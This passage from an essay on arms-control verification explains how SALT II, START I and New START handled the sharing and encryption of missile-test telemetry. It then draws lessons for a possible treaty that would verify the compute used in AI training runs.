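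Openness is also hard to reverse. If the treaty collapsed after two years, the parties could remove the power meters, but rivals would still know the methods published in that time. A host that worries about revealing a single ratio is unlikely to accept that risk just to hide the ratio, so it would also need to want the other benefits of openness.

### The exchange of missile-test data

The United States spent decades negotiating with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, over data that could both verify a treaty and reveal a weapon's design. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration, called telemetry, to its engineers. The other side can often pick up these signals too.

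SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, limited the weight a missile could carry and the number of warheads it could carry in tests. Each side had to check compliance with its own satellites and listening posts. The treaty allowed each side to encrypt telemetry unless this impeded verification, so they could easily dispute which measurements the other side needed. When Ronald Reagan withdrew from the agreement in 1986, he cited Soviet encryption of missile-test data as one of the violations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

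START I, signed in 1991, replaced this vague rule with detailed ones. Its *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, as later amended, gave each side 65 days after a test to hand over recordings of everything the missile had broadcast. The launching side also had to explain how the data were encoded, but it had to identify the measurements and give the conversion factors only for the ones needed to work out:

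- the acceleration of the missile's stages and of the mechanism that releases its warheads;
- when these parts separated;
- when the missile released each warhead.

A receiving state could therefore have a complete recording and still not know what many of the numbers meant. The protocol also allowed some encryption, mainly for retired missile types and for up to two tests a year of one current type. Even then, a state could encrypt only data about the warhead-carrying front section after it separated from the rest of the missile.

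Acceleration mattered because START I limited the weight that missiles could carry. An analyst who knows a missile's acceleration and can estimate its engines' thrust can calculate the missile's weight. This is also an inference from two facts to a third, but here the negotiators wanted the other side to make it.

New START, which took effect in 2011, didn't limit payload weight, so its parties had less need for telemetry data. The treaty's telemetry annex, published by the U.S. Government, bars encryption only on launches whose data a state might share. On any other launch, the state may hide its telemetry by any method. The annex also rules out sharing data from the vehicles carrying the warheads. Under the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 2* (2012), the shared data start when the first stage ignites and normally end when the final stage receives the command to release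 its payload.

The treaty allowed exchanges on up to five launches a year, but for 2011 the two sides agreed on only one each. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, criticized this as further weakening a system that negotiators had already downgraded from verification to a transparency measure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange* reported that the next exchange also covered one launch each.

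A compute treaty could copy parts of this arrangement. For example, each side could disclose the exact compute of one training run a year and report only whether its other runs complied. If the host chose the run, it would presumably pick an unremarkable one, so the disclosure would reveal little about its best recipe. The treaty body would also learn little about how fast training was improving, unless it chose some of the runs itself.

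Missile negotiators needed data mostly from the missile's engines and stages, while the most sensitive data came from the warheads, so they could stop the recording when the two separated. In a compute treaty, a rival can use the same number to check compliance and to infer efficiency. Negotiators can make that number less precise or release it later, but they can't split it into a part to share and a part to keep secret.
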